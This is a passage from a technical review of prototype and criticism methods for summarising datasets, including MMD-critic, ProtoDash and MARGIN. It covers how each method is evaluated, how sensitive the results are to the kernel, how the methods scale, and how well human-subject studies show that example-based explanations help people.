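Much of the problem was that selecting photographs by averaged score took too many from some classes and too few from others. When Tailor and colleagues required equal numbers from each class, all the averaged methods improved substantially, though they remained below information gain. A random sample roughly preserves the class proportions without this rule, but averaging the scores does nothing to preserve them.

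## Whether the selected examples stand for the data

Tests usually measure how well prototypes can replace the full dataset in another task, most often classification. Methods designed to summarise data do reasonably well, but a set of examples can succeed at such a task and still be a poor summary. The selection also depends on the kernel and on how many examples the user requests, so what a viewer sees partly reflects those choices.

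### Classifying digits with the prototypes alone

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic's prototypes on the 9,298 postal-code digits in the USPS collection. They used a nearest-prototype classifier on the raw pixels to compare MMD-critic with k-medoids and with Bien and Tibshirani's coverage method, for sets of up to about 4,000 prototypes. MMD-critic's error rate was similar to or lower than that of the other methods. Compared with them, it did best with the first few prototypes, where the error fell fastest.

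Small sets matter most for a summary, because nobody would look through a set of 4,000, which is more than half of the usual training set of 7,291 images. The comparison also lacks a useful baseline, a set of randomly chosen prototypes. *Conditional Distribution Compression via the Kernel Conditional Mean Embedding* (2025) describes kernel herding, a close relative of MMD-critic's search that also lowers the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) one point at a time. According to *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026), herding and similar greedy methods work well in practice but have no guarantee of beating a random sample. In the six-point example (0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12), the greedy pair $\{1,6\}$ has an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of 0.167, while the average over all 15 possible pairs is 0.30.

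High accuracy doesn't show that prototypes are typical, as with Tan and colleagues' prototypes along the border between the 4s and the 9s. Suppose again that 0 and 1 have one label and the other four points have another. The prototypes $\{1,2\}$ classify all six points correctly, but both come from the same cluster, so a viewer would learn nothing from them about 6, 7 or 12. The pair $\{1,6\}$ is a much better summary, with an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of 0.167 compared with 0.417 for $\{1,2\}$, but it gives 2 the wrong label.

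Small groups also have little effect on accuracy. If a group makes up 3% of the data, misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by only three percentage points. Bien and Tibshirani themselves emphasise the value of seeing the prototypes and treat classification as a secondary use.

*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) introduces ProtoScore, a benchmark that scores prototypes on several properties. In the paper's example with heart recordings, one model's four prototypes represented four of the six clusters in the data. An error rate alone wouldn't show which clusters had no prototype.

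### Choosing prototypes to match a different dataset

Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested whether ProtoDash could adapt its prototypes to data with a different mix of digits. They drew 1,500 candidate images at random from one part of the MNIST digit collection. From the other part, they built target sets of 5,420 images in which a single digit made up from about 10% to 100% of the images. Each method chose 200 prototypes from the candidates, and a nearest-prototype classifier used them to label the target images. The researchers averaged the results over the ten digits and 100 resamplings.

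When the digits were balanced, ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than k-medoids. As the targets became more skewed, ProtoDash's accuracy rose sharply while that of k-medoids hardly changed. When the target contained only one digit, ProtoDash put all its weight on candidates showing that digit.

ProtoDash used the target images, whereas k-medoids summarised the 1,500 candidates without them and so could not adapt to them. The task also becomes easy at full skew, because a classifier whose prototypes are all 3s will label every image a 3. Gurumoorthy and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adapting MMD-critic to use the target images, which improved its results, but ProtoDash remained more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that ProtoDash can match a chosen target, but not that it gives a better summary of an ordinary dataset, since it was less accurate than k-medoids when the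 digits were balanced.

Their retail study also matched one group to another. A large retailer had two years of online records for about 80 million customers, including about 2 million members of its loyalty scheme. ProtoDash selected about 1.5 million regular customers to represent the loyalty members. The researchers then trained a model on both groups to predict how much customers would spend, and tested it on people who had later joined the scheme. Its error was less than half that of a model trained with the adapted MMD-critic's selection, and also lower than that of a model whose training data included every regular customer.

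Of the 100 regular customers with the largest weights, 83 joined the loyalty scheme in 2017. This is far above chance, since the researchers knew of only 9,878 regular customers, about one in 8,000, who had joined the year before. But the selected customers' weighted average number of visits was in the top 1% for regular customers, and their weighted average spending was in the top 2%, so a simple list of the most active customers might have predicted new members nearly as well. Gurumoorthy and colleagues don't report that comparison. The result shows that ProtoDash found people who resembled loyalty members, but not that those 100 people summarise the regular customers, or even the 1.5 million prototypes.

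### Training a classifier on the criticisms

The tests above leave out criticisms. *MARGIN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to compare them. The method connects each image to its nearest neighbours, removes the image and those neighbours from the dataset, and measures how much the MMD changes when the image alone is put back. It selects an image as a criticism if this change differs sharply from the changes measured for its neighbours, and it takes prototypes from places where neighbouring images produce similar changes.

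Anirudh and colleagues trained one nearest-neighbour classifier on prototypes only and another on criticisms only, again using the USPS digits. MARGIN's prototypes were about as good as MMD-critic's, and better when neither method used labels. Its criticisms gave a much higher test error than MMD-critic's. Anirudh and colleagues count this in MARGIN's favour, because they expect criticisms to be poor training data. Their reason is that criticisms often include outliers, points on the boundary between classes, and points from regions with little data.

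High error is a questionable sign that criticisms are good. A set of mislabelled images would produce even higher error, while a valid 7 written in an uncommon way would lower it by helping the classifier recognise other 7s written that way. MMD-critic's lower error could therefore mean that its criticisms were more informative. A better test would be to add small groups of known examples to a dataset and count how many groups appear among the criticisms.

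### How much the kernel decides

The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* lists dependence on the similarity measure as a limitation of the approach. To see how strong this dependence can be, take the six points with the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|x-y|}{w}\right),$$

where similarity falls to zero at a distance of $w$. The earlier calculations mostly used $w=2$. The table gives MMD-critic's two prototypes and first criticism at other widths, with ties going to the smaller number.

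| Width $w$ | Prototypes | Criticism | Witness value at the criticism | Witness value at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all points tie | all remaining points tie | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1 and 6 | 12 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 1 and 6 | 12 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 2 and 7 | 6 | −0.194 | 0.111 |
| 8 | 2 and 7 | 6 | −0.146 | 0.083 |
| 16 | 2 and 7 | 6 | −0.073 | 0.010 |

(In the first row, the value for 12 assumes it isn't one of the prototypes.)

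At a width of 1, different points have no similarity, so none is more typical than another. At widths of 6 and above, the criticism is point 6, which is right next to a prototype. At a width of 16, the isolated point 12 ties with point 0 as the last choice for a criticism. That ranking depends on an arbitrary choice between points 2 and 6, which are equally good first prototypes at that width. If point 6 is chosen first, the prototypes are points 1 and 6, and point 12 ties as the first choice for a criticism.

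If only positive witness values count, 12 is the criticism at every width from 2 to 16.

A user can choose the width by cross-validation, as Gurumoorthy and colleagues did, if there is a prediction task with known answers. Someone who only wants to know what the data are like has no such answers. Babbar and colleagues describe a trade-off that applies here too. A prototype represents a small neighbourhood more faithfully than a large one, because the data in it vary less, but covering the whole dataset with small neighbourhoods takes more prototypes.

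Other methods depend on similar choices. K-medoids needs a distance, and Bien and Tibshirani's method needs a radius. Prototypes can still be used despite this dependence, but the selection should be run at several widths, with more trust placed in examples that keep appearing.

The number of prototypes also affects the summary. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a study of loan data that used ProtoDash to select six prototypes and kept the top two. Experts in the field considered two too few and preferred three or four. Gurumoorthy and colleagues instead stopped adding prototypes when more would barely improve the score. This gave ten prototypes for each health questionnaire, 200 for the digits and 1.5 million for the retailer. The rule may suit a program that will train on the selected data, but it does not limit the prototypes to a number that a person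 can study.

### Are criticisms just outliers?

The reviewer who likened Kim and colleagues' criticism step to outlier detection also suggested that the paper's baselines were "straw-men", because they were all methods for choosing prototypes. Two later papers, one by Gurumoorthy and colleagues and one by Anirudh and colleagues, compared their criticisms with MMD-critic's, but those comparisons don't show whether any of these methods improves on an outlier detector.

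MMD-critic can give the opposite answer to an outlier detector. Suppose the six-point dataset contains 100 copies of every point except 12, which still occurs once. With the original kernel, the prototypes are still 1 and 6. The isolated point has an average similarity to the data of only 1/501, all of it from itself, so its witness value is 0.002, the lowest absolute value of any point. An outlier detector would pick 12 first, but MMD-critic's first criticism is another copy of 6. Its witness value is −0.20 because 6 is one of the two prototypes but makes up only a fifth of the data.

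The diversity term partly corrects this. If the user requests three criticisms, the first two are copies of 6 and 1. Every remaining point except 12 is similar to one of them, so 12 is the third. This could help explain why Kim and colleagues found outliers among the criticisms in their digit experiment. But in a large dataset, the witness function alone is poor at finding single unusual cases and better at finding groups that the prototypes represent too little or too much.

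Anyone who wants to find isolated errors should therefore run an outlier detector as well.

### Rare cases, label errors and noise

A criticism may be a valid rare case, a labelling mistake or a damaged record, and the witness value doesn't distinguish between them. In the earlier six-point example, with labels and the local kernel, the point 2 had the same witness value as the point 12, although 2 had neighbours with a different label and 12 was isolated. Someone cleaning a dataset might correct a point like 2 but should probably keep one like 12.

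Separate scores can help sort the criticisms. To find label errors, Anirudh and colleagues replace MARGIN's MMD calculation with a count of the neighbours that share an image's label. An image with a wrong label stands out because its neighbours share a different one. A correctly labelled rare case may also stand out if its nearest neighbours belong to another class, so somebody still has to look at the examples.

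MMD-critic can leave any small, distinctive group out of the prototypes while over-representing it among the criticisms. The Alan Turing Institute suggests checking a hiring dataset for this pattern, in which the prototypes leave out certain demographic groups and the criticisms contain a disproportionate number of people from minorities. It describes the pattern as revealing inequities in how someone collected the data. But in the earlier example with groups of 97 and 3, the small group had no prototype until there were 17 prototypes, and one of the first two criticisms came from it. This would happen even if the group also made up exactly 3% of all applicants. Finding out whether a group is under-represented requires comparing its share of the data with its share of the relevant population.

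### Repeating the selection on slightly different data

If a summary reflects the data, small changes to the data shouldn't alter it much. Eckert and colleagues repeated their selections on ten overlapping training sets for each real dataset. They measured consistency by Jaccard similarity, the number of points two selections share divided by the number of distinct points across both. *SPOT*'s greedy transport method scored 0.076 on average. At that score, two selections of equal size share about 14% of their points, although any two of the training sets share nearly 90% of theirs.

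Eckert and colleagues attribute the low scores of several methods to the way those methods make a series of local decisions, so that an early change affects every later one. Greedy search is vulnerable to the same problem. Their own method, which looks for larger features in the shape of the data, was more consistent, with a score of roughly 0.23.

Selections with little overlap can still give the same summary. In the group of 97 nearly identical points, two runs could choose different points and show a viewer practically the same thing, yet have a Jaccard similarity of zero. A fairer measure would compare how similar the selected points are, for instance with the MMD between the two selections. Which points are chosen matters more if people will act on individual examples. A doctor who studies one unusual patient record, for example, might draw a different lesson if a slightly different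 dataset had put another record in its place.

### Datasets too large to compare every pair

A full similarity table for 60,000 images has 3.6 billion entries and takes up about 14 gigabytes at four bytes each. A table for a million images takes up 4 terabytes. ProtoDash doesn't need to store the whole table, because it can compute each candidate's average similarity one comparison at a time and afterwards needs only the similarities that involve a selected prototype. But it still has to compare every pair once, so ten times as much data takes a hundred times as long.

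The simplest remedy is to compute the averages on a random sample. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 points estimates each average with a standard error of at most 0.005, however large the dataset is. This is usually enough to find the dense regions, but a group that makes up one in 100,000 points has about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample.

Kernel thinning chooses a smaller set of real data points by dividing the data into candidate subsets, then improving the best one by swapping points. The basic version takes time proportional to the square of the dataset's size, so *Weighted quantization using MMD* (2025) left it out of a comparison on MNIST. Faster versions split the data into smaller batches, thin each batch and combine the results.

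*Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* uses thinning algorithms that run in nearly linear time and reduce $N$ points to about $\sqrt N$, so a million points become about 1,000. For suitably smooth functions, the error in an average over these points is of the order of 1/1,000, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/32 for a random sample of the same size. A thousand points are still too many for a person to study, but MMD-critic can choose prototypes from them with a million comparisons. To avoid losing rare cases, MMD-critic should look for criticisms in the full dataset and use the thinned set only to estimate average similarities.

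Another remedy is a low-rank approximation, which replaces the $n\times n$ similarity table with the product of an $n\times r$ table and its transpose. With a million points and $r=1{,}000$, the smaller table has a billion entries instead of a trillion. *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) shows that when such a product approximates the similarities well, a nearly linear-time test for differences between two datasets can be about as sensitive as the best quadratic-time tests. But finding the approximation can itself be slow. One construction in *Coreset selection for the Sinkhorn divergence and generic smooth divergences* (2025) takes time proportional to $n^2r$.

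These approximations can also remove small groups. In the example with 97 and 3 points, the similarity table has two main components, with sizes (eigenvalues) of 97 and 3. The best rank-one approximation keeps the first and discards the second, so the small group is lost before the search for criticisms begins.

### Describing a large collection in words

Some recent systems summarise a collection in words instead of choosing examples. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) does this for sets of images. The system answers a question about each of ten random images, such as what colours it contains, and combines the answers into a guess about the whole set. It then forms more general versions of the guess, such as "warm colour" for "golden yellow". A model that matches images with text checks these versions against every image, starting with the most general. The system keeps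 the most specific version that holds for at least 80% of the images and uses it to generate a more detailed question.

Riccio and colleagues tested this on 221 sets of between 50 and 4,112 images. In some sets, all the images shared a caption, which the system had to recover. Their system averaged 0.345 when a language model scored the results, compared with 0.302 for an existing model that captioned just one image from the set. The single-image captions scored higher on a measure of shared wording, at 0.251 against 0.210. One image can be enough to guess a caption that the whole set shares.

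The 80% rule makes this kind of description very different from a set of prototypes and criticisms. In the dataset with groups of 97 and 3, the first ten images would include any from the small group only about 27% of the time, and even then a guess specific to that group would fail the check. In the six-point example, the largest group has only half the points, so a description could contain only what the groups have in common, while prototypes would show that the groups exist.

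Descriptions of differences avoid part of this problem because a feature can be rare and still be much more common in one set than in the other. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies the idea to driving images, building on methods that propose differences and then rank them. A benchmark for such methods has 150 pairs of image sets from the web, with 100 images in each set, and 37 more pairs based on ImageNet. A user could apply the same approach to a dataset and its prototypes. This would give a criticism in words, naming a kind of image that the prototypes under-represent, and the viewer would then have to look for examples.

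For text, Jiang and colleagues found rare patterns by looking for features that occur together unexpectedly often. They used a sparse autoencoder to label each document with features from a language model, then scored each pair of features $i$ and $j$ by

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of documents with feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. Two features that appear only in the same 10 of 1,000 documents get the highest possible score, 1. By contrast, leaving a group of that size out of the prototypes could add as little as 0.0002 to $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs whose names had different meanings.

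The researchers tested the method by adding ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones. In one case, the added texts were in Croatian and contained many emojis. The method recovered the planted patterns, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents. On real data, the method found that features for offensive language in internet comments tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion.

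The named features also make it easier to see what the similarity measure is based on. For example, a user can keep only the features related to tone and group the documents by tone instead of subject. With an ordinary embedding, the user can't easily tell whether similarity reflects tone or subject.

Written summaries can state how common a pattern is, which a row of photographs can't, and they take less time to read than thousands of examples. But they can be wrong, and they only cover concepts that the system can recognise and name. A prototype is a real data point, so it may show a detail that nobody thought to describe. Jiang and colleagues still expect users to read the documents behind a pattern before deciding what it means. So for large collections, it makes sense to use descriptions to find patterns and real examples to check them.

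## Whether the selected examples help people

Researchers justify prototypes, criticisms and influential examples by arguing that they help people understand data or models. Few have tested this with people, and the existing tests measure different things. At least three outcomes matter:

- predicting the model: someone who has seen the examples can tell what the model will do with a new input;
- finding faults in data: someone notices wrong labels, or a misleading pattern that a model could learn;
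- relying on the model appropriately: someone accepts its correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones.

The same examples could improve one outcome and worsen another. Clear, typical photographs might show a viewer how a classifier treats ordinary pictures, but also make the viewer too confident in its labels for unusual ones.

The two main studies of prototypes with criticisms test how well people learn the categories in a dataset. They don't directly measure any of the outcomes above.

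### The MMD-critic pilot study

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic on four men, using animal photographs from ImageNet. Each question showed six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph to assign to one of the groups. Guessing would be right one time in six. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. The researchers varied what the participants saw of each group.

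| What participants saw | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Random images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 | 0.67 |

The first three conditions had the same number of images, so criticisms replaced some of the prototypes. Participants were more accurate with criticisms but took about a third longer than with prototypes alone. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features among the prototypes.

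Four people gave 72 scored answers, or about 18 per condition if the questions were evenly divided. In that case, the 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms is about two answers. If the reported standard deviations describe differences between participants, one person must have scored below 15% with prototypes alone, while the other three averaged at least 95%. The apparent benefit of criticisms could therefore come from one person's bad results. The number of participants is also uncertain, since a results slide in Jitkrittum's presentation gives it as three.

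The gap between prototypes with criticisms and random images is larger, at 32.5 points or about six answers. This is a reason to run a proper study, which Kim and colleagues said they intended to do, but four people are too few to show how large the benefit is or whether other people would benefit.

A NIPS reviewer pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Random images would also add variety to a set of prototypes. To show that MMD-critic's witness function matters, the study would have needed a condition with prototypes and a few random images. The reviewer also noted that psychologists have studied how people learn a concept from examples and non-examples. That research is relevant, although a criticism is an unusual member of its group rather than a non-example.

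Kim and colleagues define a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. But in their pilot, the correct answer was the photograph's group in the dataset, not a trained model's output. The pilot is therefore evidence about how well people understand data, which is what MMD-critic summarises.

### A larger test with 1,600 answers

Stock and Cisse ran a similar test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw six images from each of six classes and chose which class a new photograph belonged to. The test compared MMD-critic with two methods that choose images based on a classifier's behaviour, one using adversarial attacks and the other using confidence. For each method, the six images were either all prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. A seventh condition used six random images per class, and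 accuracy was 49.80%.

The researchers kept only answers that took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, which left 1,600.

| How the images were chosen | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 55.02% | 57.06% | +2.04 |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% | −2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% | −3.08 |

In Stock and Cisse's results, accuracy fell for two of the three methods when criticisms were added. This contradicts their claim that adding criticisms "always helps to better grasp the class distribution".

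None of the changes is larger than one would expect from chance. Stock and Cisse report a standard deviation of about 3.2 points for each condition. This can't describe individual answers, which are either right or wrong and would have a standard deviation of about 50 points. If the answers were evenly divided, there were about 229 per condition, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is

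$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{229}}\approx0.033,$$

or 3.3 points. The reported figures are therefore almost certainly standard errors. The standard error of a difference between two conditions is about $\sqrt{3.24^2+3.24^2}\approx4.6$ points, so even the largest change, −3.08, is only two-thirds of a standard error.

The evidence that adversarial selection works best is also weak. The largest gap between any two of the seven conditions is 7.7 points, or 1.7 standard errors. Researchers usually look for about 2 standard errors, and they should require more when the gap is the largest of 21. Even the best condition isn't clearly better than random images.

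The study is still large enough to cast doubt on a big benefit. For MMD-critic, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding criticisms runs from about −11.5 to +6.5 points, which excludes the 12.5-point gain in the pilot. The interval may need to be wider if some people answered several questions. The two studies also used different participants and images. A small benefit is still possible, but detecting a true gain of two points would take nearly 10,000 answers per condition.

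Stock and Cisse's study doesn't settle the reviewer's objection either, because no condition combined prototypes with random images.

### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers call a person's ability to predict a model's outputs "simulatability". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, its output and the explanation, then predict the model's output for a changed version of the input.

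Tan and colleagues tested prediction more directly than the two studies above. In their user study of tree ensembles, people predicted the model's output better with prototypes than with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input's features. This supports prototypes as an alternative to feature-based explanations, but the comparison doesn't show whether carefully chosen prototypes are better than random examples labelled with the model's outputs.

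Even well-chosen examples can mislead, because a viewer has to guess why the model treats them as similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters when the model is using the shape. This could also happen with prototypes chosen by forest distance, since the viewer sees the examples but not the trees used to measure their similarity.

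Typical examples may also be the wrong ones for this task. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites earlier research in which examples near a class boundary were often more informative than those closest to the new case. In the six-point example with a classifier that cuts at 1.5, the prototypes 0 and 6 show only that the cut lies between them, while the points 1 and 2 show that it lies between 1 and 2. The paper also notes that prototype methods often assume subject knowledge that non-experts lack.

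Studies with people are slow, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its subtitle that these simulators "can bypass explanations". If a language model can work out the answer from the input alone, its success is not evidence that the examples would help people.

### Finding faults

Per-prediction attribution can be used to find bad training data, but the usual tests don't involve people. When Koh and Liang looked for mislabelled emails, for instance, they measured how early the errors appeared in a ranking. A human checker would also have to recognise each error.

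Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice when a model relies on a misleading cue, such as a model that diagnoses knee arthritis from a hospital tag on the X-ray. They built faulty models by adding a cue, such as a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to one class of training images. They counted a model as faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of the images it had put in other classes to the cue's class once the cue was added.

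They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible misleading cues. Some participants saw training images ranked by influence functions. Others saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a named feature such as stripes. Another group saw heatmaps of important pixels, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings for three of these conditions.

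| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw influential images gave both the faulty and the sound model a median rating of 3, with or without a warning. Among people who had no warning, both models were rated 4 with predictions alone, so the images made people more sceptical without helping them tell the two models apart. With a warning, the faulty model's rating was also one point lower than with predictions alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model.

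The choice of test image may explain part of this. Adebayo and colleagues found that, for a faulty model, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue. But they advise starting from a test image that contains the suspected cue, so someone has to suspect it first. A dataset summary needs no test image, so it could in principle reveal a cue that nobody expected, but the study didn't include such a summary.

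### Influential examples with more variety

In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) argue that influential examples are hard to learn from because they lack diversity and contrast. For one spam text, the four most influential training messages were nearly identical. A reader could learn from them that similar texts were labelled spam, but not what would have made a text legitimate.

Their method, AIDE, sorts the most influential training examples into four groups, according to whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether their label matches it. From each group, it chooses a set $E$ of $k$ examples that maximises

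$$\sum_{z\in E}\bigl(\alpha\,|I(z,t)|+\beta\,P(z,t)\bigr)+\gamma\,D(E).$$

Here $I(z,t)$ is the influence of training example $z$ on test input $t$, $P(z,t)$ is their similarity, and $D(E)$ is one minus the average similarity among the chosen examples. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts. The user sees different groups of examples depending on whether the prediction is correct, wrong or ambiguous.

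In one case, a classifier mistook a photograph of a fish for one of a dog. The supporting and opposing training images both contained people, so the researchers suspected that the classifier associated people with dogs. They then found other misclassified photographs of fish with people in them. This case illustrates how the method could expose a fault, but the researchers who found it had designed the method.

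They also tested whether AIDE could find a rule they had planted in the training labels. They added 110 French messages to a collection that had none, and labelled 88 of them as spam. Among the examples chosen to support the prediction on a French message, 99% of AIDE's followed the rule, compared with 93% for ordinary influence and 59% for relative influence. For a second rule, about short messages with question marks, the figures were 88%, 52% and 22%. Relative influence did badly because it demotes examples with a high loss, which were the ones that revealed the rule. This supports Barshan and colleagues' view that outliers can be useful for repairing a dataset.

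In a user study, 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors, rated AIDE's explanations. According to the paper's detailed counts, 31 agreed that the explanation of a correct prediction helped them understand it. Fewer agreed for a wrong prediction (26) or an ambiguous one (24), where people most need help. The paper reports that everyone found the contrast helpful, but its detailed counts show 32 people agreeing and one neutral.

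These ratings show that people liked the explanations, but they don't show whether people understood the model. The volunteers answered no questions with right or wrong answers about the model, and they saw no other method for comparison. Nematov and colleagues left out other methods because the volunteers might have guessed which one the researchers preferred, and they acknowledge that a larger study could have used a separate control group. They also mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a complex system.

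Satisfaction with an explanation can vary for reasons unrelated to understanding. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated explanations from a network that compares parts of a medical image with learned prototypes. She found 89% of the explanations convincing when the network predicted a malignant mass, but only 50% satisfactory when it predicted a benign one. These are one person's ratings, and a high rating doesn't mean the prediction was correct.

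### Knowing when to rely on the model

Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice, counts these cases separately from those where people follow wrong advice or overrule correct advice. Separate counts can show a problem that overall accuracy hides.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 of 100 cases. People who follow it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, make $56+6=62$ correct decisions. If an explanation persuades them to follow it 90% of the time, again whether it is right or wrong, they make $72+2=74$. Their accuracy rises by 12 points because they follow the model more often, even though they now catch only two of its 20 errors instead of six.

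*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes user studies in which explanations based on rules or examples were persuasive and often made people rely more on predictions, even when these were wrong. Poché and colleagues report that people generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but being convinced is useful only when the model is right.

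A second experiment by Stock and Cisse shows how easily one can mistake agreement with a model for success, although it used highlighted image regions instead of examples. They altered photographs so that a network mislabelled most of them, then asked five people whether each predicted label was relevant. For 22% of the labels, at least four of the five agreed when they saw the whole image. This rose to 31% when they saw only the regions most important to the network. Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the impact of such errors. The regions sometimes drew attention to a real object that matched the label, but sometimes hid the context that showed the label to be wrong, so greater agreement could also mean that people had become easier to mislead.

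Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, ran two experiments with 320 people in total. Some saw the three nearest training images, while others saw heatmaps or only the classifier's confidence. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the heatmaps were no more effective than the nearest images. But the nearest images aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the prediction, so the result doesn't show whether tracing a prediction to its training data helps people.

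The wider research on reliance is also inconclusive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 papers that used objective measures. The effect on appropriate reliance was positive in seven, negative in five and absent or not explicit in six. The papers cover many kinds of intervention, not just examples, so they show that an intervention may not improve reliance, but they can't settle whether prototypes or influential examples help.

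### Comparing a summary with examples for one prediction

No study appears to compare a dataset summary with influential training examples on the same task. Recent work often tests something else. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), for instance, compares several explanations for loan decisions, but its example-based condition shows the three nearest training cases. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) includes a participant study on attribution.

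*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) provides the closest comparison. The researchers studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Some users saw "normative" examples, which are other people's drawings of the same object. Others saw "comparative" examples, which are drawings from other, similar classes. Normative examples resemble a summary of one class, while comparative examples are closer to an explanation of a particular mistake.

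When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve people's opinion of it, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations. That might be an advantage if the aim is appropriate reliance, since someone who has just seen the system fail shouldn't necessarily think it more capable. But the reported results cover people's perceptions, not whether they could predict the network's next mistake. Neither kind of example measures how much the training data influenced a prediction.

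*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues (2024) that compared local explanations based on image features with global explanations based on prototypes. Radiologists who saw the local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without being aware of the influence. The two kinds of explanation differed both in what they explained and in whether they used examples, so the result could mean that doctors need information about the patient in front of them, that highlighted features work better than prototypes, or both.

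A fair test would use the same model and the same number of images for three groups. One group would see prototypes and criticisms, another would see influential examples for a few predictions, and the third would see random training examples. All three would then predict the model's outputs on new inputs, look for a planted fault in the data, and decide which of the model's answers to accept. The researchers would need roughly 1,600 independent answers per group, as many as Stock and Cisse had in total, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups when accuracy is near 50%.
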